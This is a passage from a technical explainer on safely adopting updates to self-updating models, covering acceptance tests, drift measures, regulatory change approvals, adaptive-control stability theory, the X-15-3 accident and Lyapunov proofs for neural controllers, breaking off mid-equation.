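# Safe adoption of self-updating learned models during deployment

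## What is a self-updating model, and why is adopting an update a separate decision?

A self-updating model is a machine-learning model that keeps changing its own parameters, the numbers set by training, after deployment. Most deployed models don't change this way; developers train, test and release them, then leave the parameters fixed until the next release. Updating during deployment has long been used in adaptive control, a branch of engineering older than deep learning. An adaptive controller keeps revising its estimate of the system it controls, so an autopilot can adjust as an aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Some adaptive controllers now use neural networks, and some language models update their weights (another word for a network's parameters) to store information from the text they process.

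Each round of learning produces a new version of the model. The version in use is the incumbent, and the updated version that might replace it is the candidate. Adoption is the step at which the candidate becomes the incumbent and starts to act. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) argues that adoption is a separate decision from learning. A candidate may fit recent data but do worse on everything else. The learning procedure usually optimizes one narrow objective, while users rely on a much wider range of abilities. An update can also change the process that produces the next round of evidence. Lonkar writes mainly about software agents that revise their own prompts, memories and tools, but applies the same principles to weight changes.

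### Three running cases

*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (Altawaitan and Atanasov, 2026) presents a controller that keeps a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, on its path while it carries an unfamiliar payload. In control theory, the machine being controlled is called the plant, and the rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. Here the policy relies on a neural network that predicts how the quadrotor will move under a given thrust and torque. The network is trained before the flight, and during the flight the onboard computer corrects it by comparing its predictions with sensor readings. These corrections leave the original weights unchanged and adjust only one small matrix per layer. Each matrix starts at zero, so resetting them all to zero restores the original network. Every correction changes the predictions the policy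 uses to choose flight commands, so it changes those commands too.

The second case is an intrusion detector, a classifier that sorts network connections into benign traffic and attacks. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. A statistical monitor compares recent traffic with an older sample and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. The operator then trains a new classifier on recent traffic. This cycle is slower than the quadrotor's because people have to label connections before they can score a classifier on them.

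The third is a language model that keeps training on the text in front of it. In the design of Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model takes in a long text in batches of about a thousand tokens (word fragments). After each batch the system works out how badly the model predicted each next token and moves the weights a small step towards better predictions:

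$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ is the weights after batch $i$, $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\ell_t$ is the prediction error on token $t$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The updates store a compressed form of the text in the weights, so the model no longer has to look back over all of it. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change. The designers put a second, fixed layer next to each of them to store what the model learned in its original training.

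All three systems can run in a closed loop, in which the model's outputs affect the data it later receives. The quadrotor always does, because its commands determine its motion, and its motion determines the next sensor reading. The language model enters a closed loop once it starts to write, because Tandon and colleagues train it for a further step whenever its own output fills a batch. The detector is in a closed loop if analysts label only the connections it flags, or if it trains on its own classifications. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) treats such a two-way loop as the defining feature of a digital twin, a computational model that stays synchronised with a physical system and guides decisions about it. In a closed loop, a faulty model can produce data that hides its fault.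 For example, if a detector stops flagging one kind of attack and analysts look only at its alarms, it will have no new examples of that attack to learn from.

### The update cycle

The cycle begins when the system records its inputs and, later, the correct answers, or labels. Because labels can arrive late, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two clocks. Any quantity that needs labels lags by the labelling delay, while checks that use only the inputs run immediately. The quadrotor has almost no labelling delay because its next sensor reading gives the correct answer for its last prediction.

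A training routine then turns the data into a candidate, and it should work on a copy of the deployed model. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a paper on forecasting models for cryptocurrency markets, describes a system that copies the whole deployed model, including its input scaling and its queue of pending labels, and trains the copy. The two versions then run side by side, and users don't receive the candidate's forecasts until labels from after its training have come in. Lonkar adds that developers must freeze the candidate before they draw the test data. If they use a test result to improve it, they have a new candidate, which needs a fresh test.

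The next step is the acceptance test, which many papers call a gate. This is the rule for adopting the candidate, rejecting it, or deferring for lack of evidence. Rejection and deferral both leave the incumbent in place, but they call for different responses. The operator can discard a rejected candidate because it has failed, but needs more data to find out whether a deferred candidate is good. Sadeghian and colleagues use a form of deferral earlier in the cycle. Their system retrains only if a detector has signalled change, enough labels have arrived, and the incumbent has measurably declined. If there are signs of change but one of the other conditions fails, the system alerts a human and keeps serving the incumbent.

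Operators can adopt an update gradually. Software engineers commonly give a new version a small share of live traffic first, a practice called canary deployment, and Sadeghian and colleagues put every retrained model through two such stages. Monitoring continues afterwards, and if the new version performs poorly, the operator can roll back to an earlier one. In Sadeghian and colleagues' scheme, a rollback also suspends retraining. If corrupted data caused the failure, the suspension lasts until the corruption clears or a time limit runs out. Without that pause, the system could retrain on the same bad data and produce the same bad model.

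Rolling back a language model can be very simple. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) describes a system that restores the original model by resetting its changeable weights when a conversation ends. But as Lonkar points out, restoring parameters doesn't undo anything outside the software. It doesn't repair a quadrotor that hit a wall or recover files taken by an intruder whom a weakened detector let through.

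The cycle of Tandon and colleagues has no acceptance test, so the weights $W_i$ replace $W_{i-1}$ as soon as they are computed. This is reasonable if the weights are soon reset, but much harder to defend if the changes persist from one user to the next.

### What an alarm establishes

An environment change is a change in the world or in the incoming data. From here on, "drift" means movement of the model away from a reference version. Much of the literature uses "drift" or "concept drift" for environment changes, which makes it hard to say that traffic has changed while a detector monitoring it has not.

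Not every change in a model's environment calls for an update. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers from a change in the mix of inputs alone. An example of the first is a pattern of network connections that used to be harmless but now belongs to an attack. An example of the second is an office installing new video software, where the old rules still hold for the new traffic. Corruption from a broken sensor or a faulty data feed alters the recorded inputs but not the relation the model ought to learn, so adapting to it is a mistake. However, a monitor that tracks the error rate may give the same alarm for corruption as for a real change, and a system that retrains and adopts the update on every alarm will then adopt a model fitted to corrupted data.

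Suppose the change is genuine. The alarm still contains no comparison between two models. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues define the value of a replacement as a weighted average of the candidate's lead over the incumbent in the time windows that follow:

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \lambda_k\,(a'_k - a_k)$$

Here $a'_k$ and $a_k$ are the balanced accuracies of the candidate and the incumbent on the traffic of the $k$-th window after the decision, $H$ is the number of windows, and the $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative weights that sum to one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on attacks and the accuracy on benign traffic. Replacing the incumbent is worthwhile only if $V$ is positive or, if deployment has a cost, larger than that cost. The monitor's score depends only on the traffic, so it cannot establish that the candidate would do better. The incumbent may still perform well on the new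 traffic, or the candidate may have learned from too few examples. Because $V$ concerns future traffic, even a labelled sample from today gives only an estimate of it. *When to Retrain* (2026) finds that research has concentrated on detecting change and given less attention to when acting on a detection is worth the cost.

### Why approval lapses, and why freezing is no escape

When people approve a model, they approve one exact set of weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, list what builds up around a released language model: a benchmark report, integration tests, a review by testers who tried to provoke failures, and perhaps an external sign-off. All of it refers to those weights. Their own method keeps each update so small that rounding the weights returns the released file bit for bit, so the operator always has a fixed reference to return to. But they do not claim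 that the validation of the release carries over to the updated model, which computes a different function. It may not carry over because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a change in parameters can change behaviour anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the update.

Requiring a new approval for every update would rule out continual learning, so regulators allow some changes to be approved in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that a high-risk system in the EU needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act's *Recital 128* exempts systems that continue to learn, provided that the provider determined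 the changes in advance and had them assessed at the start. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. (Shortly before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, CERRE expected the high-risk rules to apply from late 2027 or 2028.) In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a medical device manufacturer file a plan of future changes along with the device. The National Law Review explains that one authorisation can then cover both.

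Such approvals cover a range of future models, most of which do not exist yet, and it can be hard to tell whether a particular update falls within that range. CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool that a company retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may change more for some demographic groups than for others, and it is unclear whether that counts as a substantial change.

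Freezing the model would keep the approval intact, but the model would then operate in conditions the approval did not cover. Traffic drifts from what the detector learned, motors wear, and payloads change. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes walking robots that typically fall soon after a sudden load or a restricted joint if their policy cannot adapt. Delay causes a milder form of the same problem, because the old model keeps making predictions until retraining finishes. An acceptance test that defers too readily is therefore not a safe default, because it effectively freezes the model without anyone having decided to.

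### Three measures of drift

Drift is measured against a reference version of the model, commonly in one of three ways. Parameter drift is the distance between the two versions' weights. Behavioural drift is the difference between their outputs on the same inputs. Performance drift is the difference between their scores on some task.

A toy detector shows how much these can differ. It reads two traffic counters, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in ordinary traffic, and flags a connection when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The reference version has $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ and $c = 10$. The detector's operator compares versions on 1,000 labelled connections, of which 40 have scores between 9.9 and 10, 20 of them attacks.

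| What changes | Distance in parameters | Verdicts that differ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights swap, to $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 1$ | 1.41 | 0 | none |
| The threshold falls to 9.9 | 0.1 | 40 | none |
| The model stays the same, but attackers change tactics | 0 | 0 on the old connections | a fall on new traffic |

The swap is a large change with no visible effect, at least until one counter breaks and the two versions give different results. The small change to the threshold alters 40 verdicts. It catches 20 more attacks and raises 20 more false alarms, so accuracy stays the same, though the people who answer the alarms would notice. In the last row, the score falls without any drift, because the environment has changed. Measuring drift in performance therefore requires scoring both versions on the same cases, since comparing this month's score with last month's mixes the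 effect of drift with that of a changing environment.

Measures of behaviour depend on the choice of test cases and settings. Kaplan advises testing language models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, since a shift may appear in only one setting. The choice of reference matters as much. Each update to the toy detector might lower its threshold by only 0.1 relative to the incumbent, but fifty such updates take it from 10 to 5. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, therefore recommend regularly comparing the model with a stable earlier version. They also observe that a model that never learns will forget nothing, so low drift is no evidence that a model is good.

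### Three questions for every adoption

An update may be based on uninformative data. A quadrotor that has hovered in still air for a minute has produced thousands of measurements, but almost all of them concern its weight, and very few show how it will turn with the payload attached. An estimator will still return numbers for both. Engineers use the term excitation for enough variety in the data to tell the parameters apart.

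Determining whether the candidate is better than the incumbent requires cases that were not used in training, because the candidate will look better than it is on the data that produced it. There must also be enough of these cases for a statistical test to distinguish an improvement from luck.

Switching to a candidate model can cause harm even if the candidate is more accurate than the incumbent. For example, an abrupt switch between two flight controllers can throw an aircraft off course even when each controller is stable. Other systems may also depend on how the incumbent behaves. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one model scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set the thresholds for warnings on the ward. An update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients, but it also shifts the scores, so the other two models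 may receive inputs outside the range in which they were validated.

A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. Lonkar applies the same principle to mandatory constraints such as access permissions, which no gain in task score can justify violating. The remedies also differ. If the data are uninformative, the decision should be deferred until better data are available. A candidate that loses the comparison should be rejected. If the switch is unsafe, making it more slowly or at a better time may be enough.

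## What does classical stability analysis guarantee, and which of its assumptions do neural networks break?

An adaptive controller may revise its parameters many times a second, which leaves no time to compare each new set with the current one. Control engineers therefore try to prove, before the system starts, that no sequence of updates from a given rule can destabilise the plant. With such a proof, the controller can adopt every update immediately. The proof holds only if the plant meets its assumptions, and several of them fail or weaken when the controller is a neural network.

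### A proof for one unknown number

Let $x$ be the error of a plant, such as the tilt of a platform that ought to be level. If nothing acts on the plant, the error grows or shrinks at a rate $a$. The controller adds a correction $u$ proportional to the error:

$$x' = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx$$

Here $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$, and $k$ is the gain, in the sense of the controller's multiplier. Together the two equations give $x' = (a-k)x$, so the error dies out if $k$ is larger than $a$. The designer doesn't know $a$ and cannot pick $k$ in advance, but can let it rise for as long as any error remains:

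$$k' = g x^2$$

The positive number $g$ sets the speed of adaptation. To show that this rule works, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system is stable. Choose any margin $m > 0$ and let $k^* = a + m$, a gain that would make the error decay at rate $m$. The controller never uses $k^*$, which appears only in the proof. Then define

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}$$

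and work out how $V$ changes over time:

$$V' = x x' + \frac{(k-k^*)k'}{g} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = -m x^2$$

The designer chose the update rule so that the terms in $kx^2$ cancel. Since $V$ never rises, $x$ and $k$ both stay within limits set by the starting value of $V$. Since $V$ also cannot fall below zero, the area under the curve of $mx^2$ over all time is at most that starting value. The error's rate of change is limited too, so it cannot keep producing tall, ever-thinner spikes and must go to zero.

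The gain need not reach $k^*$. It could hardly do so, because the argument works for every positive $m$ and so for every $k^*$ above $a$. In this small example we can calculate where the gain stops. The quantity $x^2 + (k-a)^2/g$ stays constant along any run, so a run that starts at $x_0$ and $k_0$ ends with

$$k_\text{final} = a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + g x_0^2}$$

With $a = 1$, $g = 1$ and an initial gain of zero, an initial error of 1 gives a final gain of 2.41, and an initial error of 3 gives 4.16. The plant is the same in both cases, so the final gain is not an estimate of $a$.

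The same calculation shows how large the error gets before it shrinks. The error grows until $k$ reaches $a$, where it peaks at $\sqrt{x_0^2 + (k_0-a)^2/g}$. With slow adaptation, say $g = 0.01$, an initial error of 1 grows to about 10. A platform that tips over at a tilt of 5 would fall, even though the theorem about long-run behavior is correct.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives the general version for plants with many state variables. Here the error is the difference between the plant and a reference model, a simulated system that behaves as the designer wants the plant to. The Lyapunov function again adds the squared error to the squared distance of the parameters from their ideal values, and the update rule cancels the unknown terms. The error goes to zero whether or not the controller ever learns the true parameters. Annaswamy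 and Fradkov consider this essential for real-time use, since the plant has to behave safely before learning is complete. Learning the true parameters requires a further condition, persistent excitation.

### A disturbance that never stops

A small constant push $d$, such as a steady wind, changes the equation to $x' = (a-k)x + d$. The rule $k' = gx^2$ can raise the gain but never lower it. If the gain levelled off, the error would have to go to zero, since any lasting error would raise the gain further. But at $x = 0$ the equation gives $x' = d$, which moves the error away from zero. So the gain grows without limit, which engineers call parameter drift.

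The growth is slow and hard to notice. Once the gain is well above $a$, the error sits near $d/(k-a)$, which gives

$$k \approx a + (3 g d^2 t)^{1/3}$$

With $a = 1$, $g = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, the gain grows from about 4 after a thousand seconds to about 32 after a million. Over the same period the error falls from 0.03 to 0.003, so an engineer who watched only the error would think the controller was improving.

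In the idealised plant any gain above $a$ is safe, but a real controller acts on slightly old measurements. With a delay of a tenth of a second, this loop becomes unstable once the gain passes about 15, and the gain drifts to that level in roughly a day. The error then starts to oscillate, which makes $x^2$ larger, so the rule raises the gain faster and the oscillation gets worse.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading algorithms of the time had this weakness. Their counterexample used a plant that the designer believes to be simple:

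$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The first factor describes a plant that responds over about a second. The second adds a response roughly fifteen times faster, which the designer has left out of the model, as is usual with fast effects. The published stability proofs did not cover this omission because they required the designer to know how many such responses the plant has.

With a command of zero and a constant disturbance of three millionths added to the output, the simulated plant seemed to settle for a long time, but one gain kept growing until the system became unstable. The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal, and the disturbance enters both. Their product therefore has a nonzero average, which the rule adds up indefinitely. Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift with sinusoidal disturbances at every frequency they tried.

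Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way to make the system unstable. They commanded the plant to follow $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$, because at 16.1 radians per second its output lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives with the wrong sign. The system became unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that looked safe for fixed gains. It settled when the command was at 8 radians per second, where the lag is smaller. They accept that a designer can avoid such commands, but a designer cannot control disturbances. They concluded that none of the algorithms they examined could be used with confidence in practice.

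### Three remedies and what they cost

Researchers responded in the 1980s by changing the theory. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two approaches. One keeps the update rule but requires commands that vary enough to hold the parameters in place. The other modifies the rule, most often with projection, leakage or a dead zone. The table shows each of these applied to the platform, with $a = 1$ and a disturbance of 0.1.

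| Remedy | Update rule | Final gain | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $k' = gx^2$ | no limit | shrinks until the delay destabilises the loop |
| Projection, $k_{\max} = 10$ | $k' = gx^2$ below $k_{\max}$, then $k' = 0$ | 10 | 0.011 |
| Leakage, $\sigma = 0.01$ | $k' = g(x^2 - \sigma k)$ | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Dead zone, $\delta = 0.02$ | $k' = gx^2$ if $\lvert x\rvert > \delta$, otherwise $k' = 0$ | 6 | 0.02 |

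Projection keeps the parameters inside a set fixed in advance. Patil (2026) shows in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* that the stability argument still holds under projection as long as the true parameters lie in that set. The designer must therefore know a range that contains a working gain and excludes the dangerous ones. If the plant changes so much that it needs a gain of 12, a controller capped at 10 cannot supply it.

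Leakage, also called sigma-modification, steadily pulls the gain towards zero. It needs no such range, but when there is no disturbance it keeps the error from reaching zero. The gain falls until it equals $a$, just enough to stop the error growing, and the error stays at $\sqrt{\sigma a}$, which is 0.1 here. Patil describes this as a bias, because leakage is gradient descent on a penalty for large parameters and so shifts the best answer away from the true one. A variant called e-modification weakens the pull as the error shrinks. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, and the usual form of weight decay in neural networks has the same formula as leakage.

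A dead zone turns off adaptation while the error is below a threshold $\delta$. The gain stops growing at $a + |d|/\delta$, so a sensible threshold depends on the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.1, the gain would rise toward 26, well above the limit of 15 that the delay imposes. The designer also has to accept errors up to the threshold.

None of these changes makes the data more informative. As Patil notes, a constraint rules out some parameter values but doesn't make it easier to use the data to distinguish between those that remain. The parameters may therefore be wrong even if they stay within bounds.

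Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He also grants that practitioners had good reason for their distrust, since several approaches had failed for reasons that nobody saw at first. One such failure is bursting, in which a loop that has run quietly for a long time suddenly starts to oscillate. The remedies address the specific instabilities that Rohrs and colleagues found, but they require some of the prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary, such as a range for the gain or a bound on the disturbance.

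### When adaptation is as fast as the plant

An older failure has to do with speed. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule, which moves each parameter $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the squared error $e^2$:

$$\theta' = -g\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

This is gradient descent, which also trains neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found it could cause instability, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters was long enough.

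A small example shows why. Let the output $y$ follow $y'' + y' + y = \theta r$, where $r$ is a constant command and $\theta = 1$ is the correct value. The plant takes several seconds to respond to a change in $\theta$. The rule, in its usual simplified form, treats the response as immediate and becomes $\theta' = -g r (y - r)$. The standard stability test for the combined equations requires

$$g r^2 < 1$$

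With $g = 0.5$, the controller settles when the command is 1 but oscillates ever more widely when the command is 2. The plant and the rule are the same in both cases, but doubling the command quadruples the effective speed of adaptation. The parameter then moves faster than the output can respond, so the rule keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections were already removing. Such a controller could pass its tests and then fail on a command that the tests left out.

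The usual protection is time-scale separation, in which the parameters change much more slowly than the plant responds. The plant nearly settles after each small change, so the error reflects the current parameters instead of a mixture of old ones. The proof for the platform worked for any $g$ without this separation because the plant in it had no delay or hidden dynamics. Fast adaptation is dangerous when either is present. Slow adaptation can also let the error grow, and on the platform it grew tenfold before the gain caught up.

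### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had a self-adjusting, or adaptive, controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 it broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

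The MH-96 came before the formal stability theory of the 1970s. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller's designers wanted the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate at every speed and altitude. The controller monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gain when it detected too much oscillation and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain close to the limit. This worked well for years, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as good as its two sister aircraft.

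Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the controller and the aircraft in simulation, relying on the transcript of the pilot's exchanges with the ground because they had no flight recordings. They represented an electrical disturbance early in the flight as a sudden loss of 80% of the effect of one control surface. The simulated aircraft slowly turned off its heading, paused at about 15 degrees, departed from its path near peak altitude and went into a spinning dive, with the adaptive gain oscillating. This matches much of the real sequence, but the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or his recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight, and they concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3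 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and says only that the interplay of controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

NASA's later reconstruction puts more weight on other failures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data to trace the loss of control to faults in the electrical power, flight control and instruments, together with a poorly designed pilot interface. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by the same three investigators, gives a timeline. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe before it was installed. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, then switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots rarely used.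 The aircraft drifted to the right while ground control repeatedly told him that his heading was good. It entered a spin and recovered after three turns.

Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation, which the MH-96 was known to produce near maximum gain. Adams had apparently forgotten to disengage the system when he took manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

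Both accounts attribute the final oscillation to the adaptive controller. They differ on how the aircraft got into a state where that oscillation was fatal. The NASA account has better evidence on this point because it draws on flight data that Dydek and colleagues did not have. Their simulation shows that one fault is sufficient to produce a similar crash and that a modern controller can handle that fault. It doesn't show that a better update rule would have saved Adams, who also had a misleading display and received false reassurance from the ground. NASA has not abandoned self-adjusting gains. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

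### Where a neural policy breaks the proof

The cancellation at the heart of the proof requires the unknown parameters to enter the equations linearly. Suppose that the plant contains an unknown effect $f(x,\theta)$ and that the controller tries to cancel it with its own estimate $f(x,\hat\theta)$. If the error otherwise decays at rate $c$ and the controller updates $\hat\theta$ by gradient descent, the standard Lyapunov function changes at the rate

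$$V' = -c e^2 + e\left[f(x,\theta) - f(x,\hat\theta) + (\hat\theta - \theta)\cdot\nabla f(x,\hat\theta)\right]$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. When $f$ is a straight line in $\theta$, the bracket is exactly zero. When $f$ is curved, the bracket is the gap between the curve and its tangent at $\hat\theta$, and no choice of update rule removes it. Annaswamy and Fradkov name neural networks as a typical case.

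If $f$ curves upwards everywhere, the bracket is never negative, so it does harm only when the error $e$ is positive. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe controllers that use this fact by computing the worst case over all permitted parameters and adding a correction to cover it. The approach extends to some networks with simple upward-curving activation functions. But in a deep network, the output may curve either way as the hidden weights change, so the method can fail.

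Many designers avoid the difficulty by adapting only the last layer. The network's output is linear in its last-layer weights, so the old proof applies, with the frozen hidden layers supplying fixed features. The proof does not apply to the quadrotor controller described earlier, because that controller adjusts a small matrix in every layer, and the adjustments in successive layers multiply one another.

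The proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would do the job perfectly, as $k^*$ did for the platform. A network of fixed size usually has no weights that reproduce the plant exactly, and the mismatch left by the best available weights acts as a disturbance that never stops, like the wind in the earlier example. The plant may also depend on something the sensors don't measure. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes a robot arm whose friction depends on its recent motion through a hidden internal state. The classical adaptive law for robot arms has a proof for ordinary friction, but that proof fails here because the same joint positions and speeds can require different torques.

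Even when suitable weights exist, they are not unique. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output, so many parameter settings are "true" and the distance to any one of them means little. Patil warns that small tracking errors and bounded estimates do not show that the data have determined the parameters, particularly in large models that learn from limited data.

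The disturbance is also harder to bound when it is a neural network's error. Engineers can often bound the strength of the gusts an aircraft will meet, but a network's error has a known bound, at best, over the range of conditions for which the designer fitted and checked it. Outside that range the error may be much larger. A proof that uses the bound must therefore show that the plant stays within the range, which itself requires the bound. Such proofs usually work only for plants that start well inside the range.

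Slow adaptation is hard to guarantee in a neural network because the network has no single speed of adaptation. One gradient step changes the network's output by roughly the step size times the error times the squared length of the gradient. In the MIT rule example, the gradient had length $r$, and a larger command was enough to destabilise the loop. In a network, the gradient depends on the input and on all the current weights, so the same step size can be safe in one flight condition and too fast in another, and its effect can change as the network learns.

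Finally, adaptive control requires knowing in which direction the controller's actions push the plant. If the correction reached the platform with its sign reversed, a rising gain would make the error grow faster, and the rule would then raise the gain again. Annaswamy and Fradkov list a known sign among the standard requirements. Backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients in a network, gives the direction in which each weight moves the command, but not how the command moves the plant. The quadrotor's controller takes this from its learned model, which is reliable on this point only where the training data contain enough variation in the commands.

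All of these assumptions at least make sense for the quadrotor, because its motion obeys the laws of mechanics. No comparable equation links the parameters of an intrusion detector or a language model to the data it will receive next, so nobody can write down the $V'$ that the proof requires.

### Proofs for deep networks

Researchers have nevertheless extended Lyapunov arguments to deep networks, mostly by accepting a weaker result. They prove that the error is "ultimately bounded", meaning that it eventually enters a region around zero and stays there, but not that it goes to zero. The size of the region depends on the disturbance and on how well the network can represent the plant.

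*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) presents a controller that recovers from faults by adapting one chosen layer of its network. The proof replaces the network with a first-order expansion around that layer's ideal weights. This makes the problem linear again, apart from a remainder that grows with the square of the weight error, so the cancellation works to first order. The tracking error and the weight error both shrink exponentially towards a bounded region, but they need not reach zero. The expansion is accurate only near the ideal weights, so the argument is more convincing when the network needs a small correction than after a large fault.

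Other proofs let all the layers change. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) covers robots for which the relation between joint movements and hand movements is unknown. It keeps the assumption about structure but allows for error, assuming that every layer has ideal weights up to an approximation error. Its Lyapunov function sums the weight errors of all the layers. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and to plants with random disturbances. It follows earlier work on ordinary deep networks, residual networks and networks with memory.

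Another design updates the layers at different speeds. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the controller updates the output layer, where the linear theory applies, in real time. It trains candidate hidden layers in a parallel process and enforces a minimum waiting time between swaps. The proof also requires the controller to collect and store, during every interval between swaps, data informative enough to determine the output weights. Under these conditions, the plant's state is ultimately bounded.

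*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) also uses stored data, with networks that model a plant's rate of change. In concurrent learning, the controller keeps using selected past measurements alongside new ones. For models that are linear in their parameters, the classical proof shows only that the original update rule reduces the tracking error. Patil shows that using stored data also reduces the parameter error, in every direction about which the data carry information. This counters parameter drift without leakage's constant pull towards zero, but the stored measurements become misleading if the plant changes after the controller records them.

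A designer can check each of the network's outputs before it takes effect instead of proving that the update rule is stable. Cirrincione and Fagiolini do this for the robot arm with hidden friction. A small attention network takes the arm's recent motion as input and sets the gains of a conventional controller. A "shield" then restricts those gains to values for which a Lyapunov function, itself a trained network, will decrease. They say that their design gives up the convergence guarantees of adaptive control and that the shield only partly recovers them. When the friction's memory was short or matched the length of motion the network received, their controller reduced tracking error by 12 and 19 percentage points respectively, compared with a deeper transformer. When the memory was long, the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs either diverged or produced a controller that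 gave the same response whatever the payload.

A learned Lyapunov function $V$ also has to be correct in every state the plant may reach. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that designers must verify $V' < 0$ over the whole state space or a representative set, because even a small violation can invalidate the stability conclusion. Checking sampled states can miss a violation, and updating the network that supplies $V$ can introduce a new one, so the designer would have to repeat the verification after every update.

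## How can a system tell whether its data are informative enough to learn from?

An adaptive controller can hold a plant steady for hours with badly wrong parameters, because steady operation doesn't produce the data that would expose them. The Lyapunov proof guarantees a small tracking error, but not accurate parameter estimates. The wrong values start to matter when noise moves them further or the operating conditions change. Engineers therefore check whether the data can separate good parameters from bad ones. These checks work well for models with a few parameters, but most of them aren't meaningful for a deep network.

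### How a quiet loop becomes unstable

A plant with only two unknown numbers is enough to show how bursting, one of the failures that Anderson reviews, can arise:

$$y' + cy = bu$$

Here $y$ is the output, $u$ is the input, and the true values are $b = c = 1$. The controller forms estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ and picks a feedback gain $k$ that would make any deviation from the target die out at rate 5 if the estimates were right. Engineers call this placing the closed-loop pole at $-5$. A deviation behaves like $e^{st}$, where $s$ is the pole, so it shrinks if $s$ is negative and grows if $s$ is positive. The chosen gain and the pole of the real plant are

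$$k = \frac{5-\hat c}{\hat b}, \qquad s = -(c + bk)$$

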